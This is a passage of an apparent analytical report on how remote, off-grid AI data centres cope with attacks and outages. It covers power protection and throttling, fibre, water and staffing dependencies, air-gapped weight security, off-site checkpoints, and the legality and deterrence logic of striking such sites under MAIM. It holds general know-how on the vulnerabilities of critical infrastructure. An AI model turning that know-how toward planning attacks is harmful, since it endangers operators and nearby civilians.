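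Song and colleagues identify another problem in the computers' power supplies, which are designed to draw constant power. Power is voltage multiplied by current, so when the voltage drops by 10%, the supplies draw about 11% more current. This can pull the voltage down further. A large grid has much more capacity to hold the voltage up than an island that has just lost some of its generators.

Solar panels and batteries have no spinning parts to provide inertia, and most solar inverters are designed to follow a voltage that something else provides. If that voltage disappears, they stop. A grid-forming inverter creates a voltage and frequency that other inverters can follow. With a charged battery, it can also respond to a power shortfall in a fraction of a second, which partly makes up for the missing inertia. DTEK's batteries have this ability.

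### Clearing a short circuit

An attack is likely to cause short circuits as well as destroy equipment. A circuit breaker normally detects a short circuit by the surge of current and disconnects the damaged section. Holbrook and colleagues report that engines and turbines deliver five to ten times their rated current into a fault, while the inverters in solar, battery and fuel-cell systems limit the current to about 1.2 to 2 times the rated level. On an off-grid site powered only through inverters, breakers may therefore fail to disconnect short circuits.

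Damage makes this worse by removing sources of fault current. Suppose one branch carries a fifth of the site's normal current, and its breaker trips quickly at four times the branch's normal load. The breaker then needs 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 times the site's rated current to trip quickly. The table assumes that the generators or inverters have a combined rating equal to the site's load, and it uses the low end of each range.

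| Power source | Fault current, as a multiple of the site's rated current | Does the breaker trip quickly? |
|---|---|---|
| All engines working | 5.0 | Yes |
| Half the engines working | 2.5 | Yes |
| All inverters working | 1.2 | Yes, with little margin |
| Half the inverters working | 0.6 | No |

The fault in the last row could keep burning until another device disconnected it. The surviving inverters might instead shut down to avoid damage, blacking out undamaged parts of the site. In both cases, the failure to isolate the fault would cause much more of the damage than the original strike.

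The circuits between solar panels and their inverters have a similar weakness. A panel delivers only slightly more current into a short circuit than in normal use, so an ordinary fuse may not blow. Panels also keep producing power in daylight, so a damaged field is harder for a fire crew to switch off than an engine. Either effect could have contributed to the fires at Niko Solar.

The usual remedy for a shortage of fault current is a synchronous condenser, a large spinning machine built like a generator but with no engine driving it. It also supplies inertia. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that an off-grid site running on renewables has to buy both synchronous condensers and grid-forming inverters. The condensers are heavy shared equipment, so a site needs several in different places.

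Engineers can also use relays that compare the current entering a section with the current leaving it. A difference reveals a fault even if the fault current is small. The relays need a communication link between the two ends, which the same attack could damage.

Dividing the campus into separate power blocks limits how far a failure can spread. Each block would have its own panels, batteries, grid-forming inverters and electrical protection, and would supply its own data halls. With ten equal blocks, a short circuit that shut down one block would stop about 10% of the computing. The drawback is that a block with damaged panels could not use surplus power from the others. If the blocks were linked by breakers that normally stay open, the operator could close them to share power once crews had isolated the fault.

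### Starting again, and the Virginia outage

A grid-connected data centre that loses power can restart when the utility restores the supply, but an off-grid one has to restart without outside power. Engineers call this a black start. A small engine or charged battery first powers the controls, then starts larger generators or inverters, and the operator reconnects the load in stages. A solar site that has used up its batteries by midnight may have to wait for sunrise. Its operator would be wise to keep some charge in reserve for a restart, in at least two places.

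A power failure at an off-grid data centre in Sterling, Virginia, shows why a second power source matters. Cleanview's *Vantage VA2* lists 96 MW of computing at the site, eight gas turbines that together produce 132 MW, 49 emergency diesel generators, and two more diesels for black starts.

The turbines went offline in July 2026, and the site ran on its diesel generators for almost 24 hours. Northern Virginia Magazine's *Sterling Resident Says Data Center’s Generators Produced Excessive Noise, Pollution* dates this to 16 and 17 July and reports that Vantage, the owner, blamed a power failure. It gives no underlying cause, and nothing suggests an attack.

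If two of the eight turbines had failed, the other six would have left the site with 99 MW, just enough for the computers but not for all the cooling. The site lost the use of all eight, so the spare turbines didn't help. The diesel generators helped because they were a separate system with their own fuel, and forty of them alone can produce 110 MW.

A remote site could copy this arrangement, but would have to store more fuel. Diesel engines burn about a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so running a 96 MW load for a day takes around 580,000 litres, or about 16 tanker loads. A 1 GW site would need about 170 loads a day. A solar campus with no engines would have only its batteries as backup.

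Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* cites the Virginia failure as one of several reasons to doubt off-grid sites. It also mentions reports that power and cooling problems took OpenAI's campus in Abilene offline for days at a time. Christian Okoye, founder of the risk-analysis firm Occam Edge, said power engineers worry that off-grid sites will miss their reliability targets. Holbrook and colleagues are more optimistic, but some of the projects they describe are expected to have 99% or 99.9% availability as islands, with plans to improve on that by connecting to the grid later. A site that struggles with ordinary faults is unlikely to cope well with an attack.

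### Running slower on less power

A damaged site doesn't have to choose between full speed and none. A chip's power use rises with its clock speed and with the square of its voltage. Higher speeds need higher voltages, so if the two rise in step, power varies with the cube of speed:

*P* ∝ *V*²*f* ∝ *f*³

Here *P* is power, *V* is voltage and *f* is clock speed. If an attack reduced the available power by 27%, the chips could still run at 90% of their normal speed (the cube root of 0.73), so they would lose only a tenth of their computing capacity.

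This rule overstates the savings for a whole data centre. Network switches, memory, pumps and current leaking through idle circuits account for power use that hardly changes with clock speed. Chips also have a minimum voltage. Once they slow enough to reach it, their power use falls only in proportion to speed, so slowing them further saves much less. The table compares the rule with two illustrative corrections. The first assumes that 30% of the site's normal power use is fixed, and the second also assumes that chips reach their minimum voltage at 70% of full speed.

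| Power available | Output by the cube rule | With 30% of power fixed | With a minimum voltage too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 95% | 95% |
| 73% | 90% | 85% | 85% |
| 50% | 79% | 66% | 58% |
| 40% | 74% | 52% | 29% |

Throttling works well for small power losses but badly for large ones. When power is very short, the operator should switch some racks off, which saves their fixed power too. On the assumptions in the last column, a site with 40% of its power could run about three-quarters of its racks at 70% speed and produce 52% of its normal output, compared with 29% if it throttled every rack.

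Some AI tasks spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so slowing the processors reduces their output less than these figures suggest. In a training run, the chips usually have to finish each step together, so one slow group can hold up the rest. To avoid this, the operator would need to slow all the chips equally or reorganise the job to use fewer of them.

Throttling also has to take effect before equipment begins to disconnect. In the earlier example, the site had less than two seconds after losing 20% of its generation. Batteries can cover the shortfall while the computers slow down, but only if some are working and charged.

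### Night and winter

A gas plant with half its engines can supply half its power all day and all night. A damaged solar plant also has to collect enough energy by day to refill its batteries. A 1 GW site uses 24 GWh a day. Scaling up Vernon's model of a 100 MW data centre gives an array of about 5.5 GW. Suppose the panels produce the equivalent of seven hours at full output on a clear summer day and 4.5 hours in winter. Ignoring storage losses, the effect of losing 20% of the array would be:

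- summer: 5.5 × 7 = 38.5 GWh a day, falling to 30.8 GWh
- winter: 5.5 × 4.5 ≈ 24.8 GWh a day, falling to 19.8 GWh

The damaged site would still have spare energy in summer, but in winter it would be about 4.2 GWh short every day. If it kept running at full speed, its batteries would run out about four hours before the panels began producing again, and it would lose 17.5% of its computing. If it slowed down immediately to a constant 825 MW, it would lose about 6% by the cube rule, or 9% if 30% of its power use were fixed. An operator should therefore start throttling on the first afternoon, before a shortage is visible.

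If the site lost half of its 18 GWh of storage but none of its panels, it could use only about 500 MW through an 18-hour winter night. If it turned off some racks and ran the rest at 70% speed, it would do about 65% of its normal work overnight and 74% over the full day. During the day, the panels would produce more than the site could use or store, so repairing the batteries would help far more than adding panels.

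Several cloudy days could stop either damaged site unless it had backup engines and fuel. Repairs would also be more urgent in winter. An operator that lost a fifth of its panels in May might have months to replace them before the loss affected computing, but in December the loss would affect computing that night.

Hydrogen storage could reduce this winter gap. *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* estimates that adding it would save a 1 GW site $1.1 billion a year compared with batteries alone. The salt cavern holding the gas would be well protected underground, but in winter the whole campus would depend on surface equipment that makes the hydrogen and turns it back into electricity.

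## Fibre, water, roads and staff: what a remote site still depends on

A campus that makes its own electricity still needs outside fibre, cooling water, deliveries and people. Nobody is known to have attacked a remote data centre through any of these, so the evidence comes from ordinary fibre faults, threats to undersea cables in the 2026 war, and proposals for data centres with no outside network connection.

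### Fibre routes

A new data centre needs an average of 135 miles (217 km) of fibre route to reach the internet's main long-distance lines, according to TeckNexus' *The Invisible Dependency in Your Enterprise AI Plan*. A desert campus could need more. Data Center Frontier's *Zayo, NVIDIA Build the Long-Haul Backbone for Distributed AI* warns that a site can have plenty of power but limited connectivity, and that this may be hard to fix once construction has begun.

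A longer cable has more places to break. *Transition-Aware Routing in Hybrid Hollow-Core/Single-Mode Fiber Networks* (2026) cites older field figures of 4.39 cuts a year per 1,000 miles of cable and a standard repair time of 12 hours. For a single 135-mile line, that means:

- cuts: 135 × 4.39 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.59 a year, or one every 20 months
- outage: 0.59 × 12 ≈ 7 hours a year

Cable in remote areas may suffer fewer cuts per mile, because fewer people dig there, but crews take longer to reach a break. Repairs are slow even in well-served areas. Ziply Fiber, a network company in the north-western US, needed nearly 30 hours of nonstop work to restore two large cables serving data centres near Portland, Oregon, though its crews arrived quickly. Both cables ran through the same underground duct, so the second could not serve as a backup.

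The best measurements of repair times come from Facebook's network between October 2016 and April 2018. According to *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019), half of the companies supplying its fibre took 13 hours or less on average to repair a failed link, and 90% took 60 hours or less. The slowest averaged 31 days. The study lists weather, terrain and travel time as reasons for slow recovery, and contrasts a remote island with a big city. *ARROW*, an MIT project on restoring networks after cuts, similarly reports that half of fibre cuts last more than nine hours and a tenth last more than a day.

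The usual remedy is a second cable on a different route. The table applies the same cut rate to 135-mile routes, on the assumption that they fail independently.

| Repair time | Outage per year, one route | Outage per year, two routes |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 7 hours | 21 seconds |
| 60 hours | 36 hours | 9 minutes |

Real networks do much worse than the figures in the last column. Each of Facebook's connection points had at least three links, yet a typical one lost all of them about five times a year. Some of those failures involved planned maintenance. The study didn't record the causes, but independent faults would almost never coincide so often. The calculation also wouldn't hold if an attacker cut both routes on the same night, and the site would then be offline until a crew repaired one of them.

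A campus can fence its own land but not 135 miles of cable, and deliberate damage to communications lines is already common. NCTA, the US cable industry's trade association, reports 18,327 attacks on communications infrastructure in 2025, up 59% in a year. Many were thefts or vandalism. In one Texas county, someone intentionally cut fibre cables, causing more than $100,000 of damage.

Long fibre routes also need powered amplifiers to boost the signal. A new route that the network company Zayo built through Oregon, California and Nevada has 13 amplifier sites. If such sites draw power from the public grid, a blackout that outlasts their backup power could disconnect an off-grid campus.

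### Undersea cables and the Gulf

A campus in Nevada can reach its American users entirely over land, but one in the Gulf that serves foreign customers depends partly on undersea cables, which are harder to repair. Five such cables cross the Strait of Hormuz close together because permits have favoured Omani waters, according to The Maritime Executive's *Why Network Engineers Are Worried About the Strait of Hormuz Crisis* (2026). They therefore share much the same risk, even though they have different owners. In the Red Sea, another cable was still running with electrical faults in April because repair ships could not safely reach it.

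*The Hormuz digital chokepoint* (Maccioni, 2026) reported in late April that the war had not damaged the Gulf cables. About 150 to 200 undersea cable faults occur worldwide each year, and fishing, anchors and other accidents cause 70–80% of them. In May, Iran's military spokesman said the country would charge fees on internet cables. Alcatel Submarine Networks, a large French cable company, then paused all its repairs in the region, according to the shipping-data firm Windward. The National's *Fears of Middle East internet cuts over Iranian threat to undersea cables* (2026) notes that repairs can take weeks even in calm times.

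Ynet's *Iran-linked ships spotted hovering over subsea internet cables after threats, report says* (2026) describes at least four vessels that reportedly slowed, circled and switched off their tracking systems near important cables. This is far from proof that they meant to cut anything. The International Cable Protection Committee, an industry body, thinks some reports exaggerate the danger, since less than 1% of the world's international bandwidth passes through Hormuz and the Gulf also has land routes. The concern is more justified for a data centre campus in the Gulf than for the internet as a whole.

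### Cooling water

Some large data centres use up to 5 million gallons of water a day, according to the Modern War Institute. That is about 19 million litres, or 525 tanker loads, so lorries could not replace a broken pipeline or failed wells at such a site. Storing water is more practical, since a pond the size of a football pitch and less than three metres deep would hold a day's supply.

Most of this water evaporates to carry heat away. The liquid piped to AI chips instead circulates in a closed loop and needs only topping up, but the loop still has to release its heat. Evaporative cooling towers need a steady water supply to do this, while dry coolers, which work like a car radiator, need very little water but more electricity for fans and chillers.

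Dry coolers suit a desert solar campus fairly well, since the hottest hours are usually sunny. Hot nights are harder because the extra cooling drains the batteries. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, notes that an evaporative site can stay within its water permit in winter and exceed it in summer. A solar campus that relied on evaporation would therefore be most vulnerable to losing water in summer and losing panels in winter.

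### Parts, fuel and people

Nobody seems to have published measured times for replacing equipment at a remote data centre. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes training clusters as costly and slow to rebuild, but gives no figures. The closest measured case is Metcalf, on the edge of a large city, where repairs to 17 transformers took nearly a month.

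Remoteness matters most for repairs that would otherwise be quick. If a cooling pump takes four hours to fit, the repair takes six hours when the part and the technician are two hours away, and 14 hours when they are ten hours away. For a transformer with a year's waiting list, an extra day on the road adds only about 0.3%. An operator should therefore keep far more pumps, valves, fans and circuit boards on a remote site than a city data centre would, since these are cheap to store but take a long time to fetch.

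A large transformer can weigh more than 100 tonnes, so it needs a strong road and bridges. Many remote sites have only one suitable road. In an emergency, that road might also have to carry repair crews, water and the 170 tankers of diesel a day that a 1 GW site would need to run on backup engines. A flood or a damaged bridge could delay all of them, and a second access road would help only if it did not cross the same bridge.

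Specialist staff are hard to replace locally. The Modern War Institute reports that 67% of new US data centres are planned for rural areas, so operators will compete for technicians in places with few of them. Off-site engineers can diagnose faults over the network, but not when the site's fibre is cut. It would be prudent to keep enough people, food and beds on site to manage for several days without a shift change.

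### Two sites lose their fibre

If a training cluster lost every outside link for 60 hours, it could keep running and save checkpoints to local storage, because its data is on site. It might lose no computing. The main risk is that researchers elsewhere couldn't see the run. If the training became unstable and nobody on site could correct it, much of the 60 hours would be wasted. Some training also has the model practise with online tools or consult models hosted elsewhere, and that part would stop.

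The inference site loses its users immediately, even though every chip still works. On Holbrook and colleagues' generous estimate that a gigawatt can earn $100 billion a year, a 60-hour outage would cost about $685 million. A large cloud company may be able to move users to other regions, but the Lowy Institute warns that governments can't easily do this with classified systems built deeply into one provider's sites. The idle chips could run any batch jobs already stored on site, which would recover some of the lost value.

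A training run spread over several campuses depends on the links between them. Cruzes argues that the most advanced training can't span distant sites because signals take too long to travel. If chips must send data and get a reply within a millisecond, they can be at most about 100 km apart.

That limit applies to chips sharing the work of a single calculation, and it is too strict for training as a whole. Each campus can train its own copy of the model on different data and periodically combine its changes with the others'. If they do this every 10 seconds, the 10-millisecond round trip between campuses 1,000 km apart takes up only 0.1% of the time. Bandwidth is a bigger problem. A model with a trillion two-byte weights takes up 2 terabytes, so sending a full set of changes every 10 seconds needs 1.6 terabits per second. Combining changes every 1,000 seconds needs 16 gigabits per second,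 though it may make training less efficient.

A run divided in this way could survive the loss of one campus, but it depends on more fibre. At the older cut rate, a single 1,000-mile link would fail about four times a year and be down for a total of 53 hours. Each failure would force campuses that synchronise every few seconds to stop or continue separately, while a 12-hour repair might barely affect those that synchronise once a day.

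### Isolating a site to prevent theft

Some security researchers want the most valuable AI systems to be air-gapped, meaning that their network has no connection to the outside world. Theft would still be possible, but a hacker on another continent would have no direct route to the model weights and would need an insider, a smuggled device or a way into the building.

The best-known case for isolation is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024). It sets out five security levels, based partly on interviews with 32 experts. Security Level 5 would plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. It requires storing model weights on a completely isolated network, supervising everyone who enters and routinely inspecting devices. RAND judged at the time that nobody could yet achieve Level 5. The experts disagreed widely about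 the highest levels. Some thought Level 3 was enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest attackers.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a draft standard for defending against attackers equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The weights are kept in "Weight Enclaves", isolated areas that each occupy a single facility, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave. A thief could copy 2 terabytes of weights in under three minutes at 100 gigabits per second, but would need about six months at one megabit per second.

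The limit works only if the weights are much larger than the data the site legitimately needs to send out. It also makes training across several campuses very difficult, because the draft bars network links between enclaves and requires large transfers to travel on encrypted drives. The draft speculatively suggests that campuses might swap their changes once a day by courier. It leaves open whether any long-distance link could be secure enough to avoid this.

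A remote location makes some of these measures easier. The draft requires shielding against radio signals that leak from computers, and these signals weaken with distance, so they are harder to intercept from several kilometres away. It also requires equipment to stop spies from learning about the computing through fluctuations on the power line, but an off-grid site has no power line leading off its land. However, guards must respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores its secrets, so a remote site would need its own guards.

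Isolation limits some kinds of work much less than others. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company close to automating its own AI research, which would gain more from using its model internally than from selling access. For inference, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes data diodes, devices that let data pass in only one direction, and concludes that builders could use proven technology today, a marked change from 2024. These sites would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted access, so RAND recommends them for national security and emergency services, not general use.

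In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the 2024 study, proposed starting with small pilot sites for inference and then building full-scale, government-owned ones. Nevo put the cost in the tens of billions of dollars. These measures protect a company's weights much better than its know-how. RAND notes in a later study that an operator can lock up weights in one place, whereas technical insights are spread across documents, messages and people's heads.

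Isolation also slows repairs, and security rules add to the delay from travel. Under the draft standard, a visiting technician without the highest clearance needs a constant escort, and critical parts need inspection before use. RAND's benchmark prioritises security over availability to the point that staff could not plug in an outside device even to fix a critical fault.

### Keeping a checkpoint elsewhere

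An air gap offers no protection against a missile, and the draft standard's walls and shielding, which protect against intruders and eavesdroppers, would do little against a large warhead. If the only training checkpoints are stored on site, a single attack could destroy months of training, much as AWS customers lost the data they kept only in Bahrain.

Keeping a backup of the weights at another site would guard against their loss in an attack, but it could also make them easier to steal. RAND warns that even if a system is otherwise secure, an attacker can steal the weights from a less secure copy. The backup therefore needs protection as strong as the original's, at a site far enough away that one attack is unlikely to destroy both. The draft standard allows this, since a company can have enclaves at several facilities.

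The limit on outgoing data that makes theft harder also stops the operator of an isolated site from sending backups over the network, so they have to go by road or air. On average, an attack then destroys the work done over half the interval between backups plus the time a backup takes to reach safety. The table assumes a 10-terabyte checkpoint, which takes 13 minutes to send at 100 gigabits per second, and a five-hour courier journey.

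| Off-site backup | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| Every hour by fibre | 43 minutes | 1 hour 13 minutes |
| Every day by courier | 17 hours | 29 hours |
| Every week by courier | 3.7 days | 7.2 days |
| None | The whole run so far | The whole run so far |

Losing 17 hours of a 90-day run means losing less than 1% of the work, so a daily courier carrying copies off site would remove most of the risk of keeping everything on one campus. A site with a fibre connection should also have a courier ready. Without one, if the fibre fails for 60 hours and an attack follows, the last off-site copy will be at least 60 hours old.

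The operator also has to plan for losing the encryption keys. RAND's benchmark for SL5 rules out any alternative way of recovering them, which gives thieves one fewer way to obtain them. But if the campus were destroyed and its hardware held the only keys, nobody could read the backup. The second site would need its own authorised keys from the start, ideally under a rule that two people must approve their use.

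## Fewer civilians nearby: law, escalation and the case for remote siting

A missile strike on a remote campus would endanger far fewer bystanders than one on a city data centre. If the data halls stood in the middle of a square solar campus 7.8 km across, nobody would live within 3.9 km of them. In a city with 5,000 people per square kilometre, about 240,000 people would live within that distance. But a government may be more willing to order an attack that would kill few people, so building remotely could also make an attack more likely.

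There is no public record of a government considering an attack on a remote, off-grid data centre, so the evidence comes from strategic argument, legal analyses written after the Gulf strikes, and attacks on other data centres.

### MAIM and its advice on siting

The best-known case for remote siting is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. A state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, might develop weapons fast enough to dominate its rivals and perhaps even overcome their nuclear deterrents. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that rivals would sabotage an attempt to gain such control before it succeeded, and that the expectation of sabotage would discourage states from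 trying. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) gives an example of what should provoke sabotage: a huge number of AI systems designing the next generation of AI without human researchers. A rival would respond in steps, called an escalation ladder, starting with spying, moving on to covert sabotage and open cyberattacks, and using missiles only if these failed. Each step would show that the rival was willing to go further, while leaving the other side a chance to stop. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to explain their ladders to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war.

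The paper's siting advice concerns the top of the escalation ladder. It recommends building large AI data centres far from major cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos during the Cold War, so that a strike on one would not endanger a city. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that such strikes might also hit the energy infrastructure used for training. An off-grid campus has a further advantage in that case, because destroying its power plant would not cut power to homes.

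The comparison with silos is imperfect because a data centre, unlike a silo, holds no weapon that its owner can fire back. Deterring an attack on a desert campus therefore depends on the owner's armed forces, and on whether the attacker expects the owner to use them in response to an attack on a data centre.

In the same paper, Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that a desert compound for a national superintelligence project would be easy to see by satellite and open to a preemptive attack. They are objecting to a proposal by some Americans to model such a project on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

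The advice and the warning are compatible, but they serve different interests. Under MAIM, rivals hold back because each can wreck the other's project, so large sites need to stay exposed. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting AI projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. Remote siting keeps a site exposed but puts fewer civilians at risk. That benefits the civilians and suits the rival, but the owner still loses the campus if it is attacked.

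### When a data centre is a military objective

The law of armed conflict divides all objects into military objectives, which armed forces may attack, and civilian objects, which they may not. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, the main rules come from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the protocol, but the same rules bind them as customary law.

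A data centre is a military objective only if it makes an "effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. For a commercial data centre, the important criteria are use, meaning what it does now, and purpose, meaning what it will do later.

The test applies to the building, not to the company that owns it. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) treats Gulf data centres as dual-use partly because US forces used an AI model that runs on Amazon's cloud, but this does not show that the buildings Iran hit ran the model for those forces. Just Security notes that US rules normally keep military data in the United States or on American bases, though another country's forces could have used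 the sites.

Under the prevailing rule, an attacker who is unsure whether a building is civilian must presume that it is. An army therefore can't lawfully bomb a data centre to find out what it does, though Iranian media gave roughly that reason for the Bahrain strike.

Legal writers mostly agree on this test but differ in how firmly they judge the Gulf strikes. Just Security concludes that the strikes were unlawful if the sites had no military use, but that public information is not enough to settle the question. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) is similarly cautious. Vincent Boulanin, a researcher on military AI, told Euronews (2026) that the target was very likely purely civilian and the strike therefore unlawful. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) makes the strongest claim, that the attacks were likely war crimes.

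Under the test, a training campus is a civilian object if it trains a commercial model with no military use, and bombing it is unlawful even if nobody lives within 50 km. Having trained a military model in the past doesn't make it a lawful target, according to Just Security. An army could attack a campus while it was updating the enemy's targeting software, but not after it had finished that work and moved on to something civilian.

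The difficult case is a general-purpose model that the developer will sell to hospitals, banks and armed forces. Just Security says that a future military use counts only if it is practically certain. A defence ministry's project would probably meet that standard during training, but a company's model that might one day help to design weapons probably would not.

A MAIM strike would probably come in peacetime, so it faces an earlier legal obstacle. The UN Charter prohibits the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Many lawyers accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but a training run is hard to describe as one. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance could count as an act of war, and predict that international norms will change as governments understand the danger. Wildeford and Delaney observe in *Mutual sabotage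 of AI probably won’t work* that present norms treat training AI as normal and firing missiles at data centres as unacceptable.

### Dual use and proportionality

People often call a data centre "dual-use" when it does both civilian and military work. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin write in the Yale Law Journal that international law has no such category. They argue that decades of attacks on dual-use objects, which most accounts trace to the 1991 Gulf War, have blurred the distinction that protects civilians. Under the prevailing view, once military use makes a building a military objective, the whole building counts as one, even if most of its servers belong to shops and schools.

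The attacker must still apply the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. There is no agreed way to weigh one against the other, or even agreement on which harm to count. If an army rents a tenth of a data centre and hospitals rent the rest, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would count damage to the hospitals' servers. According to Just Security, the United States and Israel would not count it, because a bomb can't hit one part of the building without damaging the rest.

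Both views count deaths and injuries among staff and neighbours, as well as foreseeable physical harm from the loss of service. If patients would die because a hospital lost its records, the attacker has to consider those deaths. Losing access to a banking app doesn't count unless it leads to something like severe hunger. The rule covers only foreseeable harm, and an attacker will seldom know which customers a building serves.

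Moffet and Travers take a stricter view. They argue that an attack on a shared building may be indiscriminate because a missile cannot hit only the military servers, and that the harm to hospitals, water supplies and electricity would make the attack hard to justify. Just Security treats the building as a single target and makes legality depend more on the facts of each case. Under either view, a city cloud site has more legal protection than an off-grid campus doing the same military work.

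| | City cloud site for banks and hospitals | Off-grid training campus |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a military objective? | Only if armed forces use that building or will do so | Only if its work serves armed forces or will do so |
| People near the blast | Staff, neighbours and passers-by | Staff, guards and contractors |
| Harm from lost computing | Potentially serious for patients | Little, if it only trains models |
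| Harm from lost power | Damage to a shared substation could cut off homes | None outside the site |
| Military advantage | Often limited, because copies run elsewhere | Potentially large, because there is no second cluster |

The last row needs a qualification. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), says that backups should not affect whether destroying a site offers a definite military advantage. Just Security agrees that a strike on a backed-up site can still offer one, but gives that advantage less weight against civilian harm. The advantage of destroying a training cluster with no substitute would therefore get more weight, which favours the attacker.

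A remote campus can also lose its distinctive legal position as its business changes. If the owner starts running inference for hospitals, an attack could harm patients hundreds of kilometres away. If the campus's power plant starts supplying the public grid, as Amazon's planned GW Ranch might after it connects, destroying the plant could harm households. During construction, the site may also hold thousands of workers, who count as civilians wherever they are.

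The law nevertheless supports separating military computing from civilians. Governments must take feasible steps to protect their own people from the effects of attacks, including keeping military objectives away from crowded areas. Moffet and Travers compare a military data centre in a city to a munitions factory in a residential district. South Korea keeps sensitive defence documents in a dedicated military data centre, and Just Security reports that North Korean attacks on it in 2017 did not affect civilian data. UNIDIR is less sure that the duty always requires separate buildings.

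Separating a military site from civilians protects them, but it also makes the site easier to attack lawfully. A defence ministry that moved its AI training from a shared city building to an off-grid campus would be following legal guidance, and would also remove most of the civilian harm that an enemy's lawyers would have to consider.

### Whether fewer deaths make an attack easier to order

The argument that isolation saves lives is strongest when the attacker would strike anyway. In a war like the one in the Gulf, where Iran could launch more than a thousand weapons in a day, the number of people living near a data centre may hardly affect whether it is attacked. Moving the site to a remote area then reduces deaths without making an attack much more likely. Fewer deaths should also put less pressure on the attacked country's government to retaliate, leaving more time to negotiate.

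The argument that isolation invites attack is strongest in peacetime, when a government can choose whether to strike at all. Its leaders may fear killing civilians, being condemned abroad and starting a war, and choosing a target in an empty desert reduces all three worries. In 1981, for example, Israel's government said that it had bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor before the reactor became operational because a later attack could have spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad. This explanation of the timing was self-serving, but it treated expected civilian deaths as a limit on when Israel could act.

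Both arguments can be right, and which one matters more depends on what one wants to prevent. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack on a city site would kill 200 people and have a 30% chance of starting a wider war, while an attack on a remote site would kill ten and have a 10% chance, but that choosing the remote site raises the chance of attack from 2% to 8%.

| | City site | Remote site | Remote siting is worse if it makes an attack |
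|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths from the strike | 4 | 0.8 | More than 20 times as likely |
| Chance of a wider war | 0.6% | 0.8% | More than 3 times as likely |
| Chance of losing the campus | 2% | 8% | Any more likely |

In this example, the desert site saves lives in the strike itself but slightly increases the risk of a war, which could kill far more people. The owner is also four times as likely to lose the campus. If the chance of attack rose only from 2% to 4%, remote siting would reduce both strike deaths and the risk of war, and only the owner would be worse off.

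The risk of a wider war also depends on which country the campus is in. UNIDIR warns that a government trying to cut off an enemy's cloud computing might attack data centres in neutral countries and so spread the war. A strike on a campus in an empty part of a neutral country could have that effect even if it killed nobody.

### What MAIM's critics add

Wildeford and Delaney consider the risk of escalation the biggest problem for MAIM. In 2018 the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and a missile strike on an American data centre would probably be more provocative. China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war, in which case their threat to strike would not be credible.

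Remote siting partly answers this objection, because a strike that killed ten people would give the United States less reason to respond with nuclear weapons than one that killed hundreds. The threat of a strike would therefore be more credible, which would strengthen MAIM but put the campus at greater risk. A more credible threat could still reduce the number of attacks if it persuaded governments not to start the most dangerous projects.

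Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are judging MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to retaliate, whereas under MAIM a state disables a project before it becomes dangerous. They add that this can work even if nobody can prove who was responsible. That is a reasonable answer for covert sabotage, but it doesn't help much with missiles. A defender of MAIM, commenting beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay, accepts that the victim of a missile strike would know who fired it. The attacker would therefore have to expect a response, and missile strikes are the kind of attack for which siting matters most.

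A government could also make location less important by threatening severe retaliation for any attack. Wildeford and Delaney describe this as a risky alternative to accepting MAIM, and the same commenter calls it "effective hardening" that is plausible but destabilising. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* calls for a clear US policy to deter attacks on data centres. If rivals believed such a threat, it would protect an empty desert site as well as a city one, but they might doubt that a government would retaliate severely for an attack that killed nobody.

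Another objection, from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, is that giving up a superintelligence project is about as bad for a state as having it destroyed, so a determined government may as well carry on. Remote siting strengthens this objection by removing the civilian deaths that would have added to the harm of an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is still useful because it slows the project, forces its owner to spend money on protection and reveals the owner's intentions. None of these critics proposes putting data centres in cities to make an attack more harmful, and the law forbids using civilians to shield a military objective.

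The objection most relevant to remote sites is that rivals can see a campus without knowing what is happening inside. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that the difficulty of observing a rival's progress is a bigger weakness than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Wildeford and Delaney add that AI may advance gradually, with no clear moment at which to act. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* discusses a similar requirement, that states be able to detect dangerous progress and stop it in time.

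Isolation could make mistakes more common by lowering the cost of acting on weak evidence. Suppose a government values stopping a dangerous project at 100 units and strikes whenever the expected benefit exceeds the cost:

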